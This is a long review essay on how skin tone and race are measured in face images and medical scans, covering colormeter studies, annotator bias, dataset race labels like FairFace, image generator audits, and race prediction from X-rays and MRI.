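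The lightness of a volunteer's face ranged across photographs by an average of 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers, while the average Black and White volunteers were only 13 units apart. This comparison makes photographs look somewhat less consistent than they are, because the range is the difference between the lightest and darkest of about 18 photographs of each person. Two photographs chosen at random would usually differ by less.

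The correlation with the colormeter is a fairer summary, and it depended heavily on how the researchers took and processed the pictures:

| Source of the lightness estimate | Correlation with colormeter | Error when guessing Black or White from lightness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Various devices and dates, same site | 0.45 | 32% |
| One webcam, grey background, corrected for background lightness | 0.92 | 8% |
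| Colormeter itself | – | 9.8% |

The correlation was 0.78 for pictures from a single day, after adjusting for the average lightness of each device's pictures. Differences between devices were a major source of the variation. A camera can therefore measure skin lightness well, but only when someone sets it up to do so. The correlation of 0.92 is probably also partly due to the choice of volunteers, because a high correlation is easier to reach with two groups whose average skin tones are very different. It would probably be lower within either group.

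The volunteers also classified themselves on the Fitzpatrick scale by answering a question about burning and tanning. Their answers predicted their measured skin lightness less well than their race did. Race alone accounted for 72% of the variation in colormeter readings, Fitzpatrick type alone for 48%, and the two together for 77%. Fitzpatrick type was only weakly linked to skin lightness within each racial group, and most of the apparent link across the whole sample arose because Black and White volunteers tended to choose different types.

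In this sample, volunteers' self-reported race predicted their measured skin lightness better than the loosely controlled photographs did. Lightness in the photographs had a correlation of 0.45 with measured skin lightness, which means it accounted for only about 20% of the variation. Race would be a poorer guide in a sample that included Latino or South Asian people, whose skin tones overlap more with those of other groups.

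### A simulation in which race takes the credit

Howard and colleagues then asked how this measurement error would affect a study of face recognition. They simulated a same-person similarity score for each volunteer, using the volunteer's gender, age and colormeter reading plus random noise, but not race.

Next they analysed the scores as an auditor who didn't know the formula might. They used a statistical procedure to select from four possible explanations (gender, age, skin lightness and race), keeping only those that improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They did this 1,000 times on resampled data.

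With the colormeter readings, the procedure kept lightness in 97.2% of the runs and wrongly kept race in 16.5%, usually with a negligible estimated effect. With lightness taken from the loosely controlled photographs, it kept race in 99.6% of the runs and lightness in only 29.2%, and the estimated effect of lightness shrank to less than a third of its true size. The photographs measured lightness badly, and race was closely associated with actual skin lightness, so the procedure attributed some of the effect of lightness to race.

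The researchers chose the size of each effect themselves, so the simulation cannot show whether skin tone causes errors in real recognition systems. But it does give an auditor who finds that race matters and skin tone doesn't a reason to check how well the audit measured skin tone. The result might be true, or the photographs might have recorded skin tone too poorly to reveal its effect.

### What annotators correct and what they add

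Human judgement might be more reliable than pixel averages, so Cook and colleagues tested it against the colormeter too. They chose eight people, Black and White, with a wide range of measured skin lightness in each group, and photographed each person with three devices. About 1,500 raters then matched the faces to the Monk scale or the new scale.

The raters corrected for most of the difference between cameras. Faces looked about 22 lightness units darker in photographs from the darkest device than in those from another device, but the ratings changed only as much as they would have for a real difference of two to four units. Research on colour perception would lead us to expect this advantage.

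But the raters also judged Black people's skin to be darker than White people's when the instrument measured it as equally light. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The difference was about two steps on either ten-step scale. On the Monk scale, a real difference of nearly 18 lightness units would produce the same gap. On the new scale, average ratings were below 4 for every photograph of a White person and above 4 for every photograph of a Black person, although the two groups overlapped in measured lightness and the pixels did not show the same split.

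Eight faces is a small sample, and lip colour or some other feature might explain part of the two-step gap. But the gap is far larger than the effect of the rater's own race, which was about a third of a step. It is also direct evidence, checked with an instrument, that raters' views of a person's race affect how dark they judge the skin to be, a problem Feliciano could not rule out in her dating photographs.

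### How far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree about exact skin tone, but usually not by much. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to nearly 2,000 mugshot-style pictures of African-American men. All three agreed on only about a third of the pictures. Showing them example faces didn't help, and using the grey background to correct the colours helped only slightly. After the correction, any two raters were within one type of each other at least 89% of the time.

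*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure properly, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms as their skin tone categories. One of these sorted people's skin into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", which turns a measure of phenotype into one of observed race.

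Barrett and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 165 annotators marked the lightest and darkest skin tone that each picture might show. The choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales made no detectable difference to how much annotators agreed, but they agreed more about portraits than about medical photographs of skin that showed no whole face. A face may give annotators more information about skin tone. But Barrett and colleagues also suggest that annotators may have used the face to judge race or ethnicity, in which case the better agreement would be partly agreement about race.

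Schumann and colleagues are more optimistic. They photographed 19 people across the whole Monk scale in good and bad light, and collected 25 ratings of each picture from trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of the tone Monk had approved, and bad lighting made little difference. Ratings did differ between regions, as they had in an earlier test with professional photographers. In that test, photographers in India placed one person mostly at tones 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten annotators for a difficult picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

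These results are compatible with those of Cook and colleagues. Schumann and colleagues compared annotators' ratings with Monk's judgement of the pictures, whereas Cook and colleagues compared ratings with an instrument's measurements. If Monk and the annotators both tended to see some faces as darker than they are, their ratings would agree and the first comparison would not detect the bias. Averaging more ratings removes individual quirks but not a shared bias.

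### Automatic classification in 2026

Some recent audits still measure skin tone directly from pixels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators from Google and OpenAI, groups the skin pixels in each picture by colour, averages the largest groups and picks the nearest tone on the Monk scale. This is more defensible for generated pictures than for photographs, because apparent skin tone is all there is to measure when there is no real person whose skin the picture could misrepresent.

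Simple colour methods do badly on photographs of real people. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) collected 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people and gave each person a tone on the Monk scale. One annotator labelled everyone, and two others checked 1,000 people. The annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. An existing program called stone matched the label for 12% of the test photographs and came within one step for 28%, about as well as random guessing.

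The neural network SkinToneNet matched the labelled tone exactly for 43% of the test photographs and came within one step for 87%, which is close to the agreement between the human annotators. It did less well on some photographs from other collections, with about 26% exact and 70% within one step on two large ones. The test had to use people who were not in the training photographs, because the network had partly learned to recognise individuals. Its accuracy averaged across the ten tones was about 90% when the same people appeared in both training and testing, but 36% on new people.

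SkinToneNet worked better with the whole picture than with the skin alone. Matias and colleagues think the surroundings help it to allow for the lighting, which fits what Feng and colleagues found. But the network could instead be using hair or the shape of the nose and lips to predict skin tone. It could also be detecting which collection a picture came from, since one collection of African faces supplied more of the people with darker tones than any other. Maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced its predictions centred on the face and nearby skin, which makes the background a less likely cue but does not separate skin colour from facial features. Each label is one annotator's judgement. The annotators were told not to infer anything from race, but nobody checked the labels with a colormeter.

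Harsh light and strong colour casts still cause mistakes. Matias and colleagues note that a person with the darkest of the ten tones can look like tone 3 under intense light, and they call fully separating skin tone from lighting an open challenge. Better software can improve the guess, but the information missing from a single picture has to come from its surroundings or from assumptions about people.

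### Apparent skin tone

Thong and colleagues think apparent skin colour is the right thing to measure in a software audit, since that is all the software receives. Howard and colleagues conclude that auditors should not take skin tone from uncontrolled photographs. Which of them is right depends on what the audit is testing. Apparent skin tone is enough to show whether a face detector misses faces that are dark in the picture. To find out whether the detector fails dark-skinned people more often, the auditor needs to know people's actual skin tone, because grouping by pixels could put one person in the lighter group in the morning and the darker group in the evening.

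Researchers have checked skin colour most carefully against an instrument, but a photograph records other features imperfectly too. It flattens a three-dimensional nose or cheek into two dimensions, and the shading that would help to recover the shape depends on the lighting. The pixels are an objective record of light, but they capture only apparent skin tone and similarly imperfect traces of other features, with errors that vary from one photograph to the next.

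## How observers' race labels pass into models and back into audits

Researchers without their own annotators can sort new pictures using a race classifier trained on other annotators' labels, so a few annotators' judgements may end up in studies they know nothing about.

### How FairFace got its labels

FairFace is a collection of 108,501 face pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) say they built it because existing collections contained mostly White faces. They began with the US Census Bureau's categories and counted Latino as a race because, they wrote, it "can be judged from the facial appearance". They also separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces, which they thought looked clearly distinct. They found very few Pacific Islanders and Native Americans and dropped both categories. The other two of the final seven categories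 are White and Black.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each face. If at least two chose the same race, that became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture if those workers did not agree either. The final label does not record the vote, so a face that two workers called Latino and one called White has the same label as a face that all three called Latino. The standard is also fairly low, since three people guessing at random among seven categories would produce at least two matching answers 39% of the time.

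Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same pictures, and re-checked the faces where its prediction differed from the label. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that they did the re-checking themselves, so some of the final labels may be their own judgements.

Both steps make the labels easier to predict from a face than the workers' original answers were. Discarding disputed faces removes some of the people whose race observers find ambiguous. The re-check covered only labels that differed from the model's predictions, so it could increase their agreement with the model but not reduce it. Race labels may therefore follow facial appearance more closely in FairFace than in the judgments of people looking at the same photographs.

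Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin colour instead of race, but objected that it depends heavily on lighting, varies widely within groups and even in one person over time, and is only one feature. Skin colour, measured by typology angle, also did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones in their pictures. They therefore asked workers to judge what they call "physical race". This is close to the merger claim, if phenotype means the whole face. But they collected workers' opinions and did not measure features such as noses or lips. They also do not report where the workers lived or how they identified, although both can affect how people classify a face.

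### Labels without explanations

FairFace is unusually well documented. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) searched 92 image databases that appeared in recent research on face analysis for race and gender information, counting ethnicity and skin colour as race. They found none in 34 databases. Another 25 gave only totals for the whole collection, such as the percentage of women, and just one of these cited a source for its categories. The remaining 33 labelled individual images by race, gender or both.

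Scheuerman and colleagues found no consistent scheme for race across databases. One, RAF-DB, divides everyone into Caucasian, African-American and Asian. The great majority of databases gave no source for their definitions of race and gender, and those with labels rarely described how annotators had assigned them. Users therefore often cannot tell whether the label "Asian" came from the people pictured, a student's guess, or a search engine's results for the word.

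Fairness researchers have been little better at explaining their racial categories. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) studied 60 papers on fairness and race from FAccT, the field's leading conference. Few papers described how their categories were chosen, and fewer still justified the choice. Some used more than one notion of race in the same analysis. The categories often followed American law, but Abdu and colleagues argue that the habits of academic computer science mattered as much. A single author coded the papers, which date only from 2018 to 2020. Hanna and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference in 2020, so the sample is too early to show whether researchers took their advice.

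### The same four categories in four datasets

Classifiers trained on different datasets' labels can show how the datasets' racial categories differ, even when the datasets' makers do not explain them. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained one classifier on each of four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), using four categories that all the datasets share: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They gave the classifiers the same design and cropped and aligned all the faces in the same way. They reasoned that each classifier would learn its annotators' rules, so comparing the classifiers would amount to comparing the rules.

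The FairFace classifier matched 86% of the labels on FairFace photographs it had not trained on. The RFW classifier matched 75% of the labels on FairFace photographs, and the other two classifiers matched 64% each. No classifier did best on every dataset, but all of them did far better than chance on the other datasets, so the datasets share a core of labeling rules.

Different rules are not the only possible reason for the gap. BFW has 20,000 pictures but only 800 people, so its classifier may simply have met too few kinds of face. To test this, Khan and Fu divided each dataset into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

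κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is the share of answers that agree and *e* is the share that would agree by chance. If classifiers agreed 85% of the time and chance alone would produce 25%, kappa would be 0.8.

Classifiers trained on thirds of one dataset agreed slightly more, on average, than the four classifiers trained on whole datasets, although they had far fewer pictures. On FairFace photographs the averages were 0.60 and 0.55, and on the other three datasets the difference was between 0.02 and 0.07. The exception was LAOFIW, whose thirds produced classifiers that agreed less. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules. But thirds of one dataset also contain the same kinds of photographs and people selected in the same way, which could account for such small differences. The students in Japan, Sweden and the United States are better evidence of conflicting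 rules, because they sorted identical photographs differently.

Agreement varied by label, with an average kappa of 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The low figure for White is surprising, because human observers usually agree most about White faces. The short list of categories may partly explain this. Khan and Fu point out that it has no obvious place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, and some datasets may put similar-looking faces under White while others put them under South Asian.

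BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, and the classifiers also agreed on almost every picture of some people while repeatedly disagreeing about others. If poor lighting or odd angles had caused the disagreements, most people would have had a few disputed pictures.

To see who those others might be, Khan and Fu collected between 27 and 49 photographs of each of eight ethnic groups, two from each part of the world that the categories are supposed to cover. In every pair, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other:

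| Region | Higher agreement (kappa) | Lower agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| Europe | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| South Asia | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |

Khan and Fu think the datasets contain stereotypes. They attribute the high agreement about Black faces to a narrow idea of who is Black. They suggest that Ethiopians may be rare in the training pictures because most of the African diaspora in the United States comes from West or Central Africa. The samples are small and hand-picked, so the exact scores are rough, but the differences within pairs are large.

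These results are hard to explain if a race classifier measures phenotype. An Ethiopian woman's features are the same whichever classifier processes her photograph, so if two classifiers label her differently, something other than her features must explain the difference. A colormeter can show that a skin tone estimate is wrong, but no instrument can check a label such as "White" or "South Asian". Those labels can only be checked against what other observers say and what the woman says about herself.

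Khan and Fu expect the effects of clothes and backgrounds on the labels to act as random noise that training largely averages out. If so, the classifier applies the annotators' usual rule more consistently than they did.

### Race classifiers as measuring instruments

By 2019 most companies that sold face analysis had stopped offering race classifiers, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo, because of public incidents involving racial bias. Researchers can use free software instead, including a classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace. They tested it on about 21,000 faces from Twitter, news photographs and pictures of protests. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these faces as well, so "accuracy" here means agreement with observers:

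| Race according to the workers | Share the classifier matched |
|---|---|
| White | 93% |
| Black | 82% |
| East Asian | 76% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% |
| Indian | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% |
| Latino | 25% |

The classifier matched 82% of all labels, but White faces raised that figure considerably, and the average for everyone else was 64%. The result for Latinos is evidence against the idea that people can judge this category from the face, at least in a way that software can learn. If a researcher used the classifier to count Latinos in news photographs, it would miss about three-quarters of the people whom the workers saw as Latino. Faces that it wrongly labeled Latino would make up part of the shortfall, so the total could look reasonable while including many of the wrong people.

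The list of categories can change the race a model assigns to a face, even when the training pictures are the same. The FairFace software can sort faces into either four categories or seven. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) show both results for one photograph of a basketball referee. With four categories, the software returned White with a score of 0.94, and with seven it returned Latino with a score of 0.62. The referee's phenotype cannot explain the change, because the photograph was the same.

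The study by Colombe and colleagues is a useful test of race classifiers because they measured the same people in three ways. In 2007 newspapers widely reported research showing that referees in the men's National Basketball Association called more fouls on players of a different skin colour. The researchers asked how this publicity affected referees in the women's league, the WNBA. They collected one photograph of each of 505 players and 69 referees from the 2004 to 2014 seasons. The FairFace software classified everyone as Black or not. Two people then did the same from their first impressions, and a third settled disagreements. A separate program estimated the lightness of each person's skin on the *L\** scale.

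The software and the human raters agreed on 94.8% of the people. Both classified 335 players as Black, but the software classified 23 referees as Black and the raters classified 27. Colombe and colleagues then estimated how fouls changed with the make-up of the three-person referee crew, allowing for differences between players and between games. For the two race measures, the figures below show the change in Black players' fouls per 40 minutes, relative to other players' fouls, when the crew went from all Black to no Black referees. The skin tone figures show the change for each unit of average difference in lightness between the player and the referees. Standard errors are in brackets.

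| Measure | 2004–2006 | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, FairFace software | 0.08 (0.21) | −0.18 (0.14) | 0.21 (0.17) |
| Race, human raters | 0.11 (0.17) | −0.26 (0.13) | 0.22 (0.15) |
| Skin tone | 0.000 (0.006) | −0.020 (0.007) | 0.006 (0.007) |

None of the measures shows bias before the publicity. In the years just after it, all three suggest that players received fewer fouls from referees who looked different from them, which Colombe and colleagues call overcorrection. The evidence is strongest for skin tone (*p* = 0.003), borderline for the human raters (*p* = 0.046) and not statistically significant for the software (*p* = 0.205). The effect was small and had disappeared by 2011. A one-standard-deviation increase in the skin tone difference was associated with 0.085 fewer fouls per 40 minutes, compared with an average of about 4.6 fouls.

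The software's and the raters' estimates for 2007 to 2010 don't really conflict, since they differ by 0.075, which is less than the standard error of either. Still, a researcher who had only the FairFace results would probably have reported no effect. Each referee works about 20 games a season, so moving a few referees between categories may be enough to cause the difference. The human ratings are also arguably the better measure of race here, because the question is how referees react to what they see, and FairFace's labels come from strangers judging different people.

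Colombe and colleagues argue that the continuous measure isolates skin tone and that its stronger result makes skin tone an important part of the mechanism. They may be right, but their main results do not establish this. The average lightness was 45 for Black players and 64 for the others, so a player whose skin tone is far from the referees' is often of a different race too. The regressions used race and skin tone separately, and finding out which one matters would require a model containing both. The lightness measure also includes information that a yes-or-no category omits. Among players whom the software classified as Black, it ranged from 21 to 71, and this extra detail may be why the estimate was more precise. Some of that range comes from the photographs, since the program measured apparent skin tone.

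Auditors also use FairFace's labels to group faces when they test other software. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two emotion recognition models on FairFace pictures. Following Hanna and colleagues, they call the labels "observed race". Among sampled faces that the models had classified as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, they counted 23% of White faces, 33% of Black faces, 36% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces as smiling.

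When Khan and Stinson grouped the same kind of results by skin tone, the problem was worse for darker skin. Trouble with dark faces could explain that result, but not the figure for East Asian faces, whose skin colour Kärkkäinen and Joo could not distinguish from that of White faces. The comparison is weakened because these shares are not error rates. If people in one group smile more often in FairFace, a larger share of that group's misclassified faces will be smiling, even if the models misclassify every group equally often.

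### Vision-language models

Newer systems called vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so a user can ask what race someone appears to be without needing a purpose-built classifier. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) evaluates such models, including FaceScanPaliGemma, on FairFace's race, gender and age labels. A high score for race means that a model's answers resemble those of the FairFace annotators.

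Unlike ordinary race classifiers, these models can learn racial categories from the text that accompanies pictures. Developers train them on large numbers of such pairs, with text that people wrote for many different purposes. A caption may call an actor Black because the actor says so (self-reported race) or because the writer thought so from the picture (observed race), and nobody recorded which.

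Caption writers also choose when to mention race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, tended to match White and male faces with the word "person", and other faces with words that specified race or gender. A fixed list like FairFace's makes annotators choose a race for everyone, including White people, so it doesn't have this particular problem.

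### Generated faces

An image generator produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. A generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no self-classified race or ancestry. Observed race and phenotype should be most likely to become one dimension in such faces, because they have only an appearance.

Even so, they give different results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used four prompts that mention no race or gender, such as "a person, photorealistic", to generate 1,600 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 1,600 with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A program called DeepFace classified the race of each face, and a colour-based method estimated its skin tone. DeepFace classified 95.9% of the Gemini faces and 96.9% of the GPT faces as White, which makes the generators look almost identical. But it classified 38 of the GPT faces as Black and none of the Gemini faces.

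But the Gemini faces had darker skin on average than the GPT faces for every prompt. The gap was largest for "a person", where the average on the ten-tone Monk scale was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT. For that prompt, 94% of the GPT faces matched one of the two lightest Fitzpatrick colours, compared with 28% of the Gemini faces. An auditor who counted Black faces would therefore rate GPT's output as slightly more diverse, but one who measured skin tone would rate Gemini's as more diverse.

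DeepFace cannot have been using "White" to mean light skin. It labelled all but 65 of the 1,600 Gemini faces White. Even if all 65 were among the 400 pictures of "a person", DeepFace labelled at least 84% of those 400 White. Since 71% of the 400 had skin darker than the two lightest Fitzpatrick colours, more than half must have had skin that dark and still been labelled White. Presumably the shape of the face or the hair counted for more than skin colour.

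The audit had no human raters to check DeepFace's answers, so the classifier may have labelled too many faces White. The skin tone figures may also reflect make-up, because the women often had blush and warm colours on their cheeks, and 94% of the Gemini faces were women, compared with 29% of the GPT faces. But make-up probably does not explain the whole gap, because the prompt "someone" produced mostly women from GPT too, and those pictures had the lightest average skin tone of any GPT prompt.

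Other researchers put race into the prompt and measure skin tone in the result. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) wanted to let users choose the mix of people a generator shows. By default, the generator they studied most closely gave people in low-status jobs much darker skin. The two darkest Fitzpatrick types made up less than 2% of faces for high-status occupations and more than 48% for low-status ones. The job named in the prompt changed the skin tone the generator produced, whereas the janitor's uniform in Freeman and colleagues' experiment changed only how people classified a face.

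Nizam and Davis's system asks a language model for a list of racial groups in an occupation, then divides the pictures among prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" in whatever proportions the user wants. They use racial categories in the prompts because employment statistics are reported by race, but they score the pictures by skin tone because they don't think anyone can reliably tell race from appearance. When they gave each racial group an equal share, the two darkest skin types rose to 30% of faces for high-status jobs, and the second-lightest fell from 69% to 27%.

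To measure how evenly the skin tones were spread, they sorted the faces into light, medium and dark and calculated

*E* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the actual share of faces in group *i* and *q*ᵢ is the target share, in this case one-third. For high-status jobs, *E* fell from 0.179 to 0.023, so an equal mix of races in the prompts did produce a much more even mix of skin tones.

Prompts that balance race can still produce an uneven mix of skin tones. Suppose the prompts ask for equal numbers of White, Asian and Black doctors, and the generator draws the White and Asian doctors with light skin and the Black doctors with dark skin. The racial mix would be as requested, but two-thirds of the faces would be light, none medium and one-third dark. *E* would then be 0.222, worse than with no intervention. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that racial categories and skin tones do not correspond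 one to one, and they do not claim to have produced a correct racial mix.

Nizam and Davis also tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed demographic phrases to prompts. It overshot, making 77% to 93% of the faces dark, depending on the status of the job. They think this happened because captions often mention dark skin and seldom mention light skin, so a generator trained on them would respond strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin". This fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP matched White faces with the plain word "person". If the explanation is right, the skin tone of a generated face depends partly on whose skin colour caption writers thought worth mentioning.

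## Race information in images beyond visible phenotype

A chest X-ray does not show skin colour, hair or nose shape, and radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The networks' strong performance is the strongest counterexample to the idea that an image system can use only visible phenotype.

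### Race from X-rays and scans

The labels were patients' own reports of their race, so the networks learned to predict self-classified race. Most of the data came from three American collections, which together hold about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. Smaller collections covered chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen scan from a Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen scan from a patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

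| Scan | AUC for Black patients, same collection | AUC for Black patients, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The paper gives two figures for hand X-rays, and the test used only about 140 people. The chest X-ray results are much more reliable. The networks still identified race in X-rays from other hospitals, so they cannot have depended mainly on one hospital's practices, although they could have used practices that hospitals share. For Asian patients, the AUC on other collections was sometimes lower, at 0.91. The study left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently.

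### Body size, disease and bone

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were inferring race from other factors that correlate with it, such as body size. Those factors alone predicted race less well than the images did. Body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. For mammograms, breast density and age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the image.

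Removing suspected cues also made little difference to how well the models predicted race. The AUC was about 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Black patients have denser bones on average, and bone is bright on an X-ray, so the researchers cut off the brightest pixel values. The AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another, though some bone may have remained visible.

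A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits this account less well. The paper's main text does not discuss this figure. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding data, so a smaller training set might explain the drop, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect on how well the networks predicted race. They did better than chance on X-rays reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They still did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In most cases they did almost as well with one-ninth of the picture as with the whole. Blurring reduced performance more, bringing the AUC down to between 0.64 and 0.72.

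These results contradict the premise in Hanna and colleagues' footnote, at least for phenotype as they define it. Nobody can judge race by looking at a chest X-ray, so the image has no appearance-based observed race for phenotype to merge with. Yet for Black and White Americans, self-reported race nearly always matches the race that observers record in person. A network can therefore predict from an X-ray how strangers would classify someone, without the features those strangers would use.

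The networks may be detecting something in the patient's body. "Phenotype" could be stretched to include it, but that would not justify merging phenotype with observed race, because observers cannot base their judgements on features they never see. The signal could also come from the machine, its settings or the hospital, which are not phenotype under any definition.

### Vessel maps from infants' eyes

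In retinal images, it is hard to tell whether information about race comes from the body or from the software. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Not Color Blind*, studied 4,095 photographs of the back of the eye from 245 premature infants whose parents had described them as Black or White. This part of the eye is usually darker in Black infants, and a network given colour photographs identified race almost perfectly.

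The researchers then used software that traces the blood vessels as a grey map. Engineers had used such maps in diagnostic systems partly because they assumed that tracing removed the effects of pigment. The AUC for predicting race from these maps, calculated per infant, was still 0.995. It was 0.990 after the researchers thinned every vessel to a line one pixel wide, and 0.965 when they kept only pixels so faint that the map looked black. The test group had only 70 infants, but a colleague who repeated part of the work with a different split of the data got 0.96 for the grey maps.

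Black and White infants' vessels may really differ. Earlier studies had reported wider vessels in Black people's eyes, but width cannot explain the result, which persisted after thinning. Coyner and colleagues suspect the result comes from the tracing software, which its developers had trained on photographs of mostly White infants (93%). The software seemed to find more vessels in lighter eyes. If so, pigment affected the map indirectly, by changing how much the software traced. However, the developers had trained the software on grey pictures with adjusted contrast, and Coyner and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the result.

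On this account, the race information comes from a physical feature that only an eye examination reveals. The feature appears in the network's input as missing or extra lines, which no observer would read as a sign of race.

### Settings, machines and hospital routines

An X-ray's grey levels depend on the exposure, the patient's position and later processing as well as on the body. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the grey levels alone reveal race in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to reveal race, even though it discards all the shapes. But this does not show whether the body or the machine produced the shades, just as a pixel value in a photograph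 does not separate skin colour from lighting.

Sutariya and Petersen also describe a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical factors played a major part in how models detect race. One such factor is the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Patients too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which changes the view. If patients of one race are more often very ill when they reach hospital, the view will carry some information about race. Lotter also reported that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in some groups.

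Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease, then tested how well race could be predicted from what the networks had learned. They used only frontal views, partly because of Lotter's findings. The AUC for race was 0.64 on the original collection and 0.62 on another. These figures are not comparable with Gichoya and colleagues' 0.98, because these networks were trained to detect disease and only a final step was trained to predict race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs made no difference to the AUC for race on the original collection but reduced it to 0.59 on the other, while diagnosis stayed almost as accurate. Blacking out everything outside the lungs reduced it further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis clearly worse.

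*RadDiff* (2026) tried to describe the cues in words. It trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the images that the classifier confidently labeled White or Asian. A second system then searched for descriptions that fitted one set better than the other. Many were about medical devices, for example where an implanted port for giving drugs ended, or how far a breathing tube sat above the point where the windpipe divides. The "Asian" set also attracted more descriptions of normal lungs. The paper concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

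That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The descriptions show how the two sets of X-rays differ, but the classifier may have used something else. On the paper's own benchmark, the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time. Some of the differences were also anatomical, including large hernias and overinflated lungs. A method that looks for describable differences is poorly suited to a signal that remains in images radiologists cannot recognise as X-rays.

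### When the scanner stays the same

Using scans from a single machine is a better way to separate differences in the body from differences between scanners. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex. All the scans came from one scanner in Cheadle, England, with the same settings. A network still identified race correctly 95.9% of the time.

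The heart contributed little. Accuracy fell to 55.4% when the researchers cropped the images tightly around it, but was still 91.3% when they blurred only the heart. Maps of the areas that most influenced the network highlighted other parts of the body, such as fat under the skin, in 42% of the images and image artefacts in 50%. Some artefacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat layers, so they don't necessarily reflect the scanner rather than the person. The Black volunteers also had a higher average body-mass index (28.6 against 26.9), which could account for some of the difference in fat. An ordinary observer can partly see body build, so these scans are weaker evidence than X-rays against merging observed race with phenotype.

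In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) used software to produce two outputs from each scan, an image that kept the anatomy and suppressed the effects of the scanner, and a list of numbers that did the reverse. They then trained networks to distinguish Black from White people in three collections of scans. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for the two groups and is 50% for guessing.

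| Input | All three collections together | Trained on one, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 91% | 81–93% |
| Anatomy | 93% | 82–99% |
| Scanner effects | 68% | 50–70% |

Most of the signal therefore came from anatomy, and the scanner's contribution mostly disappeared at other sites. Anatomy and scanner effects were not fully separated, since the correct scanner set-up out of 15 could still be identified from the anatomical images 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But leftover scanner effects are unlikely to explain results that held up so well on other scanners.

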